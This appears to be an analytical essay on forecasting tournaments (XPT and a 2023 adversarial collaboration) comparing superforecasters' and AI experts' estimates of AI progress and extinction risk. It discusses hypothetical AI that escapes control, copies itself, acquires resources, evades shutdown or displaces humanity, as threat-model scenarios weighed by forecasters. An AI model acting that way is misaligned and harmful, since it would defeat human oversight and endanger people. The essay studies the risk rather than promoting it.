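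In the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Karger and colleagues report a similar result for the participants most worried about AI risk. These participants made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but their short-range forecasts were not extreme. They also overestimated how much long-range AI risk others would forecast.

Karger and colleagues explain this by suggesting that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when they were less likely to be proved wrong publicly. A wild forecast for 2024 would soon have been exposed, whereas participants won't be around to face correction over their forecasts for 2100. On this explanation, the bias is mainly among the participants who were worried about AI. The superforecasters' low risk estimates could simply be what people give when they have no strong prior belief in the danger.

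The overestimates of other people's forecasts are good evidence for this account, because someone who believes for sound reasons that AI progress will accelerate has no particular reason to think everyone else agrees. The contrast between short-range and long-range forecasts is weaker evidence, because a sincere belief in acceleration would produce it too, as in the example of the two growth rates.

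The lack of feedback also affects both sides, since a superforecaster who assumes that civilisation is robust gets no more feedback on a forecast for 2100 than an expert who assumes that it is fragile. It does not explain the superforecasters' errors about AI progress, which they made on questions that would resolve within a few years and carried bonuses for accuracy.

These findings suggest that very high risk estimates have a separate cause from expectations of AI progress, at least over the short run. The participants who gave those estimates did not predict unusual progress by 2024. It is less clear whether very low estimates also have a separate cause.

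### Predicting other people's answers

The participants who were best at predicting what others would say gave lower estimates of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute calls this skill intersubjective accuracy and measured it through reciprocal scoring. The link held for catastrophe and extinction from every source the institute asked about, and Hadshar reports that it held among superforecasters and among experts separately. These are the median AI estimates for 2100 from the best-scoring fifth of each group:

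| | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Best-scoring superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Best-scoring AI experts (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

If people who understand others' views also judge the world more accurately, that would be a reason to trust the lower estimates. Some evidence links better reciprocal scores to accuracy on short-range questions. Nobody knows whether this link holds for events decades away, because the method is new and those events have not happened.

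The superforecasters' advantage over experts may also come partly from knowing each other's views. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers, and superforecasters did better only at predicting other superforecasters' answers. As Hadshar notes, superforecasters are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. That familiarity would not necessarily make their estimates of extinction risk more accurate.

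That objection does not explain why the better predictors within each group were less worried. Perhaps people lean towards their own opinion when they guess what others will say, as the strong AI-risk proponents seem to have done, so anyone with an extreme opinion scores badly. But this habit should favour people whose own estimates lie between the two groups' medians of 0.38% and 3%, because their opinions would skew their guesses least. The best predictors' medians were below that range in both groups, so the habit probably isn't the whole explanation, though their scores also depended on questions about other subjects.

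The figures for experts are particularly fragile because, with five people, the median is one person's answer. Among the superforecasters, the best predictors' estimate of extinction was less than a quarter of the group's, but their estimate of catastrophe was only about 15% lower. They differed from their colleagues mainly over how small the already very small probability of extinction should be.

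Some good forecasters were more worried. In a comment on the institute's announcement, one reader noted that the forecasting group Samotsvety and the prediction site Metaculus had done well in a recent contest and had higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. Hadshar lists Metaculus's estimate of AI extinction risk by 2100 as 1.9%, five times the XPT superforecasters' figure.

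Samotsvety and Metaculus also expected faster progress. In January 2023 Samotsvety gave a 31% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would arrive by 2030. On 31 October 2022, the day XPT forecasting closed, Metaculus expected a weak form of AGI by 2028. This pattern fits a link between forecasts of AI progress and estimates of extinction risk, but the reader conceded that there were only a few examples and that community ties could explain them. Samotsvety's forecast also came after the release of ChatGPT, which the XPT participants had not seen.

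### Risk estimates in other fields

The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' estimates of AI, biological and nuclear risk were "highly correlated across topics". This is the best evidence that the estimates reflect something broader than an opinion about AI. Scepticism about scaling can't explain the correlation on its own, but either of Karger's suggestions could: a general belief about how fragile the world is, or a real connection between the risks.

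One commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that the general factor might be personality. About 51% of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the commenter inferred that joining was a more unusual decision for experts. The experts who joined anyway may have been especially open to unorthodox ideas. People prone to worry might also start by assuming that the world is dangerous. These traits could raise someone's estimates of every risk without changing their forecast of a benchmark score, which fits the agreement on short-run questions. This is only a guess, but the commenter proposed an easy way to test it, by giving the participants a standard personality questionnaire.

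Both groups put the risk of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, a figure forecasters can base on millions of years of data. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that before the tournament he had wondered whether experts would be more worried about every risk, perhaps because they were worse at handling small probabilities. The agreement on this risk suggests that the groups could handle tiny probabilities in much the same way when they had a record to work from.

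It also fits the idea that superforecasters distrust theoretical arguments, because the case for asteroid risk relies much less on theory than the case for AI risk does. Pandemics are a harder test. Natural pandemics have a long history, while a pandemic from an engineered virus is still mostly a theoretical danger, so superforecasters who distrust theory should differ from experts mainly over engineered viruses.

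*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) gives the XPT medians for a pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity. For an engineered virus, superforecasters put the chance at 1.5% by 2050 and 4% by 2100, while experts put it at 8% and 10.25%. For a natural virus, superforecasters gave 1.69% and 3.62%, and experts gave 5% and 8.14%. If distrust of theory explained the superforecasters' lower estimates, the groups should disagree more about engineered viruses. They did in the forecasts for 2050, but in those for 2100 they differed by about the same factor on both. Distrust of theory also can't explain the disagreement over natural pandemics, where the experts' estimates were more than twice as high.

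Experts and superforecasters disagree more about new biological dangers as the outcomes get worse. Clancy converted their forecasts into annual risks and found that the experts' implied risk of death from these dangers was about 20 times as high as the superforecasters', and their implied risk of extinction was 140 times as high.

### Comparing the gaps in odds

Comparing the size of the disagreements about AI progress and extinction risk helps show whether the same disposition could have produced both judgments. The groups were further apart on progress when the gap is measured in percentage points, but further apart on extinction when it is measured as a ratio of probabilities. Karger left readers to choose between the two measures because each is useful for different decisions.

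Odds are a reasonable compromise. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3. Suppose a disposition divides a person's odds by the same factor for every surprising outcome. Then the ratio between the experts' odds and the superforecasters' odds should be about the same on every such question. This table gives that ratio for several questions, using the figures from Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar, Clancy and Karger, and an expert median for nuclear extinction that a commenter took from the tournament report:

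| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI progress outcomes (average) | 9.7% | 24.6% | 3.0 |
| AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% | 9.8 |
| AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% | 2.3 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6.3 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8.1 |
| Nuclear extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.5 |
| Engineered pandemic by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% | 2.7 |
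| Natural pandemic by 2100 | 3.62% | 8.14% | 2.4 |
| Extinction from natural causes by 2100 | about 0.004% | about 0.004% | about 1 |

The ratio is about 3 to 1 on the AI progress outcomes and 8 to 1 on AI extinction. If a common disposition explained the whole difference on progress and affected extinction by the same factor, a factor of about 2.7 would remain unexplained. That remainder would have to come from something specific to risk, or from a disposition that affects extreme outcomes more.

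The nuclear figures support the second explanation. The ratio for nuclear extinction is almost as large as the ratio for AI extinction, even though nuclear risk does not depend on how fast language models improve. A tendency to doubt extreme outcomes would explain both ratios, as well as why the ratio is much larger for extinction from all causes (1% against 6%, or 6.3 to 1) than for catastrophe from all causes (9% against 20%, or 2.5 to 1).

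But there were only about ten experts on nuclear war, and they were mostly different people from the experts on AI. People may choose to study a danger because they think it is serious, which would make every field's experts more worried than outsiders. The correlation between the same person's answers on different topics is better evidence for a general tendency, because it doesn't depend on comparing one field's specialists with generalists.

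These ratios are rough. The 3 to 1 figure comes from averaging four probabilities and then converting the average to odds. The ratio for individual questions ranges from 2.7 for MATH to 4.3 for MMLU, and the geometric mean of the four is 3.4. The extinction figures are medians, which don't reflect how far the highest estimates are from the middle. If five people answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 5% and 20%, their median is 0.4% but their mean is 5.1%.

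The extinction ratio also depends on who answered and when. It was nearly 13 to 1 before the participants began to debate, and about 9 to 1 among those who later completed a follow-up survey. The difference between 3 to 1 and 8 to 1 is fairly clear, but its exact size is uncertain.

Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2030, while AI experts gave 9%. These forecasts suggest a gap in expected progress as large as the one in extinction risk, but only five AI experts answered. Among all 12 to 15 experts who answered, the median was 3%, which reduces the ratio to about 3 to 1.

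Superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 75%, and AI experts put it at 87%. This difference in the chance of arrival can explain only about a 1.2-fold difference in their risk estimates, whereas the median dates for advanced AI allowed for up to a twofold difference.

The follow-up survey, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023, gives a better comparison because far more AI experts took part. Hadshar reports that 78 superforecasters gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070, and 23 AI experts gave 20%, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. In the tournament, the same superforecasters had given a median 0.225% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and 21 of the experts had given 2%, a ratio of about 9 to 1. The two groups therefore disagreed much more about extinction than about AGI.

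The survey also weakens the evidence that the groups held very different views on economic growth. The AI experts' 25% chance of growth above 15% in some year before 2100 came from only five people. In the survey, the median of 23 AI experts was 5%, close to the superforecasters' 3%. Yet the experts' median was 15% when asked in the same survey about the same growth by 2070, under the name "transformative AI". An event can't be more likely by 2070 than by 2100, so at least one of these answers doesn't reliably show what the experts believed about AI progress.

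## What sceptical forecasters gave as their reasons, and what they said would change their minds

Each XPT team summarised its members' arguments for higher and lower forecasts, and Hadshar collected the arguments about AI catastrophe and extinction. One team took the direct path from slow progress to low risk, starting with scepticism about scaling. It wrote that a catastrophe of that size would probably require AGI, and that many experts doubted anyone would reach AGI by scaling up deep learning, the family of methods behind today's AI systems.

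Other teams gave further reasons to expect slow progress. One called current research a dead end for AGI, and another thought AGI would need at least one paradigm shift and probably a few. Some pointed out that enthusiasts such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made bold claims about AGI before and been wrong. One team expected hostile governments, criminals and protesters to hold AI back through attacks such as corrupting its training data. Members with higher forecasts replied that recent progress had often been faster than experts predicted.

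Most of the remaining arguments for low risk would apply even if advanced AI arrived early. Teams argued that people in remote places would be difficult to kill, and that an AI would have little reason to exterminate humans, just as humans have little reason to exterminate raccoons. They also argued that the armed forces of several nuclear powers would fight back, and that an AI might look for resources in space, where they are far more plentiful. Governments might regulate AI well, and people might refuse to let it run critical systems. A forecaster could accept all of these arguments and still expect a language model to do very well at high-school mathematics.

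The summaries don't record how many people held each view, or whether those who doubted scaling also gave the lowest risk estimates. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes a more personal account by Peter McCluskey, a participant who thought AI was underhyped. He had spent so long on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten about "smart people who thought recent AI advances were mostly hype" and had no case prepared for them. His account fits a shared cause, since anyone who thought AI was hype would naturally forecast both low test scores and low risk. But it is one man's impression, and he also noticed nobody in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning, so the sceptics he met may have given low forecasts more from a lack of information than from a shared disposition.

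If so, a better-informed debate should have changed their minds. The blogger Scott Alexander similarly suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about extinction from AI, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what divides them. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts. In the XPT, all of them had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the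 foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

The two sides worked together for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this may be the most important century in history. Most of them also questioned outside experts on AI risk in three seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each tried to summarise the other's view. They also argued on an online forum the organisers set up for the project.

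The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Extinction counted, as did a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Final forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned.

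Even these small changes had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because of how politicians and the public had reacted to AI since the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, one corrected a typing error, five raised their forecasts, and four lowered them.

At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side. Each side's answers about the other mostly matched what the other side would have written. Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as evidence that misunderstanding did not cause the disagreement, calling it moderate evidence in one place and strong evidence in another. "Moderate" seems right, because the sceptics' list left out the first argument on the concerned side's own list, which was that human survival would require many things to go right. A reader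 pointed out this omission in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. Three of the 11 concerned participants were also dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group.

### Doubts about scaling and the speed of adoption

Several sceptics in the collaboration repeated the doubts about scaling that forecasters had raised in the XPT. Gus (an alias, like the other first names below) was not convinced that larger versions of existing models would ever become "sentient", meaning something like having independent agency. Two sceptics said in follow-up interviews that AI could gain only so much from reading text. They would expect faster progress if AI could learn from sensory data as people do.

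This is the clearest case of a reason that supports both judgments, but it explains the failed benchmark forecasts less well than it first appears to. Someone can believe that scaling will never produce an independent agent and still expect it to produce a model that solves competition mathematics problems. The sceptics also gave a median 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, so most of them expected very capable AI within the century, whatever they thought about scaling in 2023.

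The sceptics had more to say about what would happen afterwards. Ash argued that any new technology in wide use by 2030 should already have a consumer market, and that human-level robots had none. Blake pointed out that old technologies often stay in use longer than predicted because people are attached to them. Some sceptics compared AI to self-driving cars, which can handle most of a journey but have been delayed by many rare situations. Others cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often find physical skills harder than intellectual ones. They thought an AI without good robots would struggle to gain power over the physical world.

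Slow adoption is a reason to expect modest economic growth and to think that dangerous AI is far off, but not to expect low benchmark scores. An AI can win an Olympiad medal in a laboratory without a physical body or any commercial use, so slow adoption can't explain why the superforecasters expected a gold medal in 2035. A broader belief that everything takes longer than enthusiasts think could explain why they expected both slow adoption and a late medal, but they also overestimated carbon capture, which is evidence against this explanation.

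### Many steps to extinction, or many steps to survival

Three sceptics said they disagreed with the other side mainly because extinction would require a long chain of events, and long chains rarely happen. Researchers would have to build a superintelligence. It would have to acquire goals that conflict with human survival, escape control, defeat every attempt to stop it, and then find and kill almost everyone. If each of these five steps has a 25% chance given the ones before, the chance of all five is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, which is almost exactly the median sceptic's estimate.

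Teshi, on the concerned side, called this way of reasoning "default-success" and described its opposite, "default-failure". In default-failure reasoning, humanity survives only if people learn to control AI systems, every leading developer uses what they learn, governments restrain the reckless, and so on. If there are five such conditions and each has a 90% chance of being met given that the earlier ones are, the chance of survival is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of disaster.

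Both calculations follow the rules of probability, but they can't both be right, because the chances of survival and disaster must add up to 100%. A sceptic who puts disaster at 0.1% and accepts the concerned side's list of five requirements for survival has to give each one about a 99.98% chance. A concerned participant who puts disaster at 41% has to give each of the sceptics' five steps to disaster about an 84% chance. The number of steps therefore doesn't show which outcome is more likely, since anyone can describe either outcome as a series of steps and add more by going into more detail.

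The two sides disagree about which events are necessary for extinction. Sceptics see the obstacles to extinction as independent safeguards, any one of which would save us. In their view, an AI that escapes control may not have harmful goals, and even if it does, killing everyone will still be hard. The concerned side doubts that the safeguards are independent. An AI clever enough to escape control would probably also be clever enough to defeat armies and design weapons, so if the first safeguards fail, the rest are likely to fail too. Wesley, another concerned participant, added that humans survive in very few of the many ways the future could go.

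It is more promising to argue about whether the steps are independent, because multiplying their probabilities gives far too small an answer when people overlook how one step affects another. A forecaster might picture a superintelligence only a little cleverer than a person, give it a 25% chance of being able to kill everyone, and then multiply by the chance that a much more powerful AI gets built. But 25% is too low for that more powerful AI. Concerned forecasters can overestimate the risk by treating each requirement for survival as separate, when a government frightened by an early accident might meet several of them at once.

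Multiplying a series of probabilities doesn't have to give a tiny result. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the risk from power-seeking AI into a series of premises. Hadshar lists the first four, to which Carlsmith gave probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%. Their product is about 14%, and his overall estimate of existential catastrophe by 2070 was 5%. One of the sceptics in the collaboration also worked through a series of questions from Carlsmith and got 0.002%, about a hundredth of the 0.2% they had been reporting. The questions may not have matched Carlsmith's exactly, but the two results differ by a factor of about 2,500. That difference must have come from the probabilities each person put in, not from the method.

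Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what the sceptics' complaint proved. One suggested that the concerned side has to rely on long arguments. Nobody has ever built AGI or a technology that could kill everyone, so a sceptic can point to history, while anyone predicting a break with history must explain how it would happen. Another accepted this but didn't think it was a defence, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. This commenter saw the failure to persuade people with excellent forecasting records as strong evidence that the argument was not good enough.

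That second reply is somewhat persuasive, but it depends on superforecasters being good judges of such arguments, and their track records come from questions that rarely need a new theory. A third commenter noted that we can't say the two sides differ in general outlook until someone checks whether the concerned participants trust many-step arguments on other subjects or only about AI. The sceptics' distrust needs the same check. Rosenberg and colleagues list this as something they would like to study.

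### Distrust of thought experiments

Some sceptics objected more to the kind of evidence than to the number of steps. Gus had become very suspicious of thought experiments after spending time on them at college. Blake compared the worry about AI to the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000, and thought that theories usually turn out to be wrong when tested unless they are grounded in something like mathematics. The concerned side answered that no type of past event is a good match for an intelligence greater than our own. If they had to choose one, they would choose the arrival of humans, which was often fatal to other large mammals.

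It was hard to trace a low number to a particular reason, as a call between Blake and Wesley shows. Wesley compared humanity to a driver whose accelerator is stuck, who can still steer while the car keeps going faster. Blake agreed that the car might crash, but said that predicting extinction by 2100 was like predicting a crash between mile marker 1 and mile marker 1.1. Blake also found it suspicious that the dangerous period would be about as long as a human life.

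Wesley then tried to find out whether Blake doubted that superhuman AI would arrive this century or doubted that it would be harmful. Blake did not rule out that it would arrive or that it would do harm. Blake also thought current safeguards looked insufficient and did not know whether anyone would invent better ones in time, but still put the risk at roughly one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was reserving most of the probability for outcomes nobody had thought of. Wesley asked why nearly all of those should be good for humans, but they ran out of time.

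This looks much more like a normalcy prior than scaling scepticism. Blake conceded several of the steps, at least as real possibilities, without changing the estimate. The estimate seems to have come from a starting assumption that humanity usually survives rather than from any particular argument. Blake's forecast on another platform, which put extinction by 2200 at 4%, also supports this reading, because it suggests that the short period mattered a great deal.

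The reasons differ in which forecasts they can support:

| Reason | Low benchmark scores | Late arrival or slow spread of powerful AI | Low extinction risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling will not be enough | Partly | Yes | Yes, because dangerous AI is far off |
| Past forecasts of AI were too optimistic | Yes | Yes | Yes, because dangerous AI is far off |
| Adoption is slow and robots lag behind | No | Yes | Yes |
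| Extinction needs many steps | No | Only for the first step | Yes |
| Thought experiments are poor evidence | No | A little | Yes |
| AI would have no motive to kill everyone | No | No | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | No | No | Yes |
| People would respond to the danger | No | Partly, through regulation | Yes |

Only the first two give much reason to expect low benchmark scores, and they are not the ones the sceptics stressed most in 2023.

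### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

People often reach a conclusion first and look for reasons afterwards. The XPT paid for helpful explanations, which also rewarded persuasive arguments, whether or not they had produced the forecast. Several things in the collaboration suggest that the stated reasons only partly explain the forecasts.

The sceptics gave broadly similar reasons, but their final estimates differed by a factor of 20,000. One of them admitted to arguing endlessly over how many zeroes to put after the decimal point, and settled on a number with "very little in the way of logic". This sceptic had earlier seen perhaps a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic therefore multiplied the forecast by ten, because today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to hold later,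 and a forecast you expect to raise is already too low.

Another sceptic doubled their forecast because most other people's were higher. A third had been reporting a higher number than they believed, partly because they disliked forecasting 0%. Forecasts this low may reflect people's habits of rounding and deferring to others as much as their beliefs about AI.

If sceptics gave low estimates mainly because they expected some people to survive in remote places, they should have been much closer to the concerned group on the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity within five years. Their median estimate for this was higher, at 1%, but the concerned group gave 32%. If nearly all existential catastrophes would involve a disaster on this scale, dividing each group's final estimate of existential catastrophe by these figures gives the chance that such a disaster would become existential, which is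 about 12% for the sceptics and 63% for the concerned. The difficulty of killing the last survivors can therefore account for a factor of about five in the 167-fold gap between the groups' estimates of existential catastrophe, leaving a factor of 32 to other causes.

People are not very good at predicting what would change their minds. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, but during the same two months several of them lowered their estimates because governments had begun to take AI seriously. Answers also changed with the time people spent on them. The organisers asked participants what their estimates would be if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. The median concerned participant said 37% after about ten minutes' thought. When the organisers asked again and suggested spending an hour on the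 question, the median was 17%.

Rosenberg and colleagues also mention personality. The sceptics met deadlines more often, spent more time on each question and answered emails more fully, which might mean they were more conscientious. Early readers of the report suspected that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. If traits like these affect how people respond to strange ideas, they could lower someone's risk estimate without that person giving them as a reason.

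### What the sceptics said would change their minds

The organisers asked participants to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. They wanted questions that would be settled by 2030. Together they came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the best of them. For each question, participants gave the chance of a yes and their estimate of existential catastrophe if the answer was yes. The estimate for a no follows from these. If U is existential catastrophe and C is a yes, then

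Pr(U | not C) = [Pr(U) − Pr(C) × Pr(U | C)] / [1 − Pr(C)].

A good crux must be able to change someone's mind and also have a reasonable chance of doing so. Rosenberg and colleagues measured this with the value of information, which is how much a person expects their forecast of U to improve, on a logarithmic score, once they learn the answer to C:

value = Pr(C) × D(Pr(U | C), Pr(U)) + Pr(not C) × D(Pr(U | not C), Pr(U)),

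where D(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log[(1 − a)/(1 − b)].

In their example, Alice puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will prove able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. A yes would raise her estimate to 28%, and a no would lower it to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the value of the question to her is 0.0045. This is only about 2% of what she would gain from learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but the question would still have been among the best for the concerned group.

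Questions about what AI would be able to do were mostly poor cruxes for the sceptics. These are the medians for several of them, along with two questions about danger:

| Event by 2030 | Chance, sceptics | Chance, concerned | Sceptics' risk if yes | Sceptics' risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 70% | 65% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
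| AI forecasts better than a team of superforecasters | 19% | 33% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| A robot assembles a complex model car from instructions | 5% | 20% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| AI writes and releases better AI-writing software without being asked | 2% | 10% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 0.10% |
| AI causes two disasters of increasing size | 0.25% | 5% | 1.3% | 0.10% |

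The first two rows are hard to explain if a single disposition produced both judgments. On coding and mathematics, the sceptics expected slightly more progress than the concerned participants did, but their risk estimate was about 200 times lower. They expected less progress on the other capability questions, especially those about robots and AI acting on its own. With at most 11 people on each side, small differences between the medians mean little. GPT-4 had just come out, so the sceptics may have expected much less progress a year earlier. If so, their expectations rose while their risk estimates stayed very low.

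The answer to the mathematics question, which covered the Millennium Prize problems, is already yes. AI agents at OpenAI had solved one of the problems by September 2026, as Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?". Both groups had thought this unlikely by 2030, and the concerned group had thought it even less likely than the sceptics did. Based on the median sceptic's answers in 2023, a yes should raise the estimated risk of existential catastrophe from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the nine sceptics who answered the question said a yes would not change their estimate.

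The best question for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. If the answer were yes, the median sceptic's risk estimate would rise tenfold to 1%, according to the main results, though an appendix gives 0.25%. Gus and Kim would both raise their estimates to 5%, Kim from only 0.02%. Kim thought that a self-copying AI would be like a virus that nobody could hunt down, and that a single mistake or angry person might be enough to release it.

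Even this question would close only about 5% of the gap. Among all the pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant that the organisers compared, Blake and Yael had the median expected change. Blake put the risk at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the answer were yes, the gap would grow to about 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If it were no, the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Combining their views on the chance of a yes gives 22%, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points. That is roughly one point less than before, and all of the reduction comes from Yael becoming less worried if the answer is no.

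Arithmetic partly explains why the cruxes were weak. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to an event that would raise their estimate to 1%, because otherwise their estimate would already be above 0.1%. So no event could be both probable and alarming to a typical sceptic. The organisers also asked about one event at a time. Several surprises together, as have occurred in the past few years, might have a much larger effect than any one of them.

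Still, the large differences between the rows of the table can't come from arithmetic alone. The sceptics said that evidence of AI acting against people would move them much more than evidence that it was capable. We should expect that from people who distrust theoretical arguments for danger but would accept direct evidence of it, not from people whose estimates are low because they doubt AI's abilities.

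Each side would also be influenced by the views of people like themselves. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether the median XPT superforecaster would put extinction risk at 5% or more by 2030. For the concerned, it was whether at least three of five well-known researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates. The median sceptic would not change their own estimate at all if those researchers did. Participants probably meant that people they trusted would change their minds only for good reasons, but they might simply follow their peers.

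One result seems to link progress and risk, but the way the participants were chosen could explain it. The organisers asked how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070. The median sceptic said 2% and the median concerned participant 43%, and across all 22 people these answers had a correlation of 0.72 with estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe. But the organisers had chosen the two groups because they disagreed about risk, and every sceptic gave such growth a lower chance than every concerned participant did. Pooling the groups could therefore produce a high correlation even if the two estimates were unrelated within each group.

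Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Vincent took such growth as a sign of AI powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella noted that the question excluded production by AI outside human control, so a yes answer would show that people had learned to control very powerful systems. Two people who expect rapid growth may therefore draw opposite conclusions about the danger.

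### How much of the gap is about AI's abilities

To estimate how much of the disagreement comes from different expectations of AI progress, we can again split each side's risk estimate into the chance that AI reaches some milestone and the chance of catastrophe if it does. This assumes that a catastrophe requires the milestone. The milestone here is powerful AI by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned gave it 88%. Dividing the final risk estimates by these figures gives 0.12% / 0.90 = 0.13% for the sceptics and 20% / 0.88 = 23% for the concerned. The two sides' estimates differed 167-fold before this adjustment and differ about 170-fold after it, so on this measure nearly all the disagreement is about what happens once powerful AI exists.

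However, the two sides seem to have expected very different things to happen next. The organisers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and have at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

These dates show that most sceptics thought displacement by 2100 less likely than not, but they don't give a probability. If, for illustration, the sceptics had said 5% and the concerned 80%, their estimates of catastrophe given displacement would be 0.12% / 0.05 = 2.4% and 20% / 0.80 = 25%. The gap between their overall estimates would then combine a 16-fold difference in the probability of displacement with a roughly 10-fold difference in the probability of catastrophe given displacement. On a logarithmic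 scale, the first difference would account for a little over half of the gap.

The split is sensitive to the invented numbers. If the sceptics had said 1%, the first part would be 80-fold and the second about twofold. If they had said 20%, the first would be fourfold and the second about 42-fold.

The 16-fold difference in displacement forecasts is partly a disagreement about risk, because displacement depends on human caution and AI's goals as well as its abilities. A very capable AI could stay under human control because people refuse to give it power, because it costs too much to run, or because its goals don't include taking over. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that by 2100 someone will have developed powerful AI but people will not be using it widely, while the median concerned participant gave 4%.

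The assumption that catastrophe requires displacement is also doubtful for the sceptics. They gave a 0.03% chance that people would deliberately use AI to cause extinction by 2100, and a 0.02% chance that AI would cause it intentionally. The concerned group gave 0.5% and 12%. People could misuse AI without losing control of it, and such misuse makes up a large part of the sceptics' total but little of the concerned group's.

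Hadshar reports that in the follow-up survey to the XPT, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The gap between the two groups therefore narrowed from about ninefold to sixfold, though the survey defined extinction less precisely than the tournament had.

When participants assumed growth above 15% in some year by 2070, the superforecasters put the risk at 1%, as they had when assuming AGI, but the experts put it at only 3%. The gap fell to threefold because this assumption worried the experts less than AGI did. The superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled under either assumption, so expecting slow progress was probably part of what kept it low. It remained well below the experts' in both cases, as we would expect if the superforecasters had a normalcy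 prior or distrusted theory.

The two sides in the collaboration were much closer over longer periods. The organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. The median concerned participant put the chance of at least one of these within a thousand years at 40%, and the median sceptic put it at 30%. But the concerned side expected most of the danger before 2100. Their median for that period was 35%, compared with 7.6% for the sceptics. The sceptics gave 20% for 2200 to 3023, and the concerned side gave 1%.

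The sceptics expected AI to become very powerful and quite possibly to do great harm, but over centuries. James said that the risk would look substantially different in the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because it would take time to build a superintelligence, more time for its goals to go wrong, and a long time for it to kill everyone. Forecasters who believe that large changes take centuries will give lower estimates both of the chance that AI takes over by 2100 and of the chance of extinction by then. That belief would have led them to underestimate test scores two years ahead only if they also expected research itself to move slowly.

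## Whether risk estimates move when expectations of AI progress rise

If expecting slow progress kept the superforecasters' risk estimates low, those estimates should have risen as AI beat their forecasts. A quicker check is to ask people to assume rapid progress and see what happens to their answers. Suppose a forecaster's risk estimate R depends on expected progress S like this:

log R = a + bS.

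If superforecasters give lower estimates of extinction risk than experts only because they expect slower AI progress, the two groups' estimates should meet when both assume the same rapid progress. If superforecasters also have other reasons for lower estimates, such as a belief that humanity is hard to kill, both groups' estimates will rise but a gap will remain. If expected progress doesn't affect the estimates, nobody's estimate will change.

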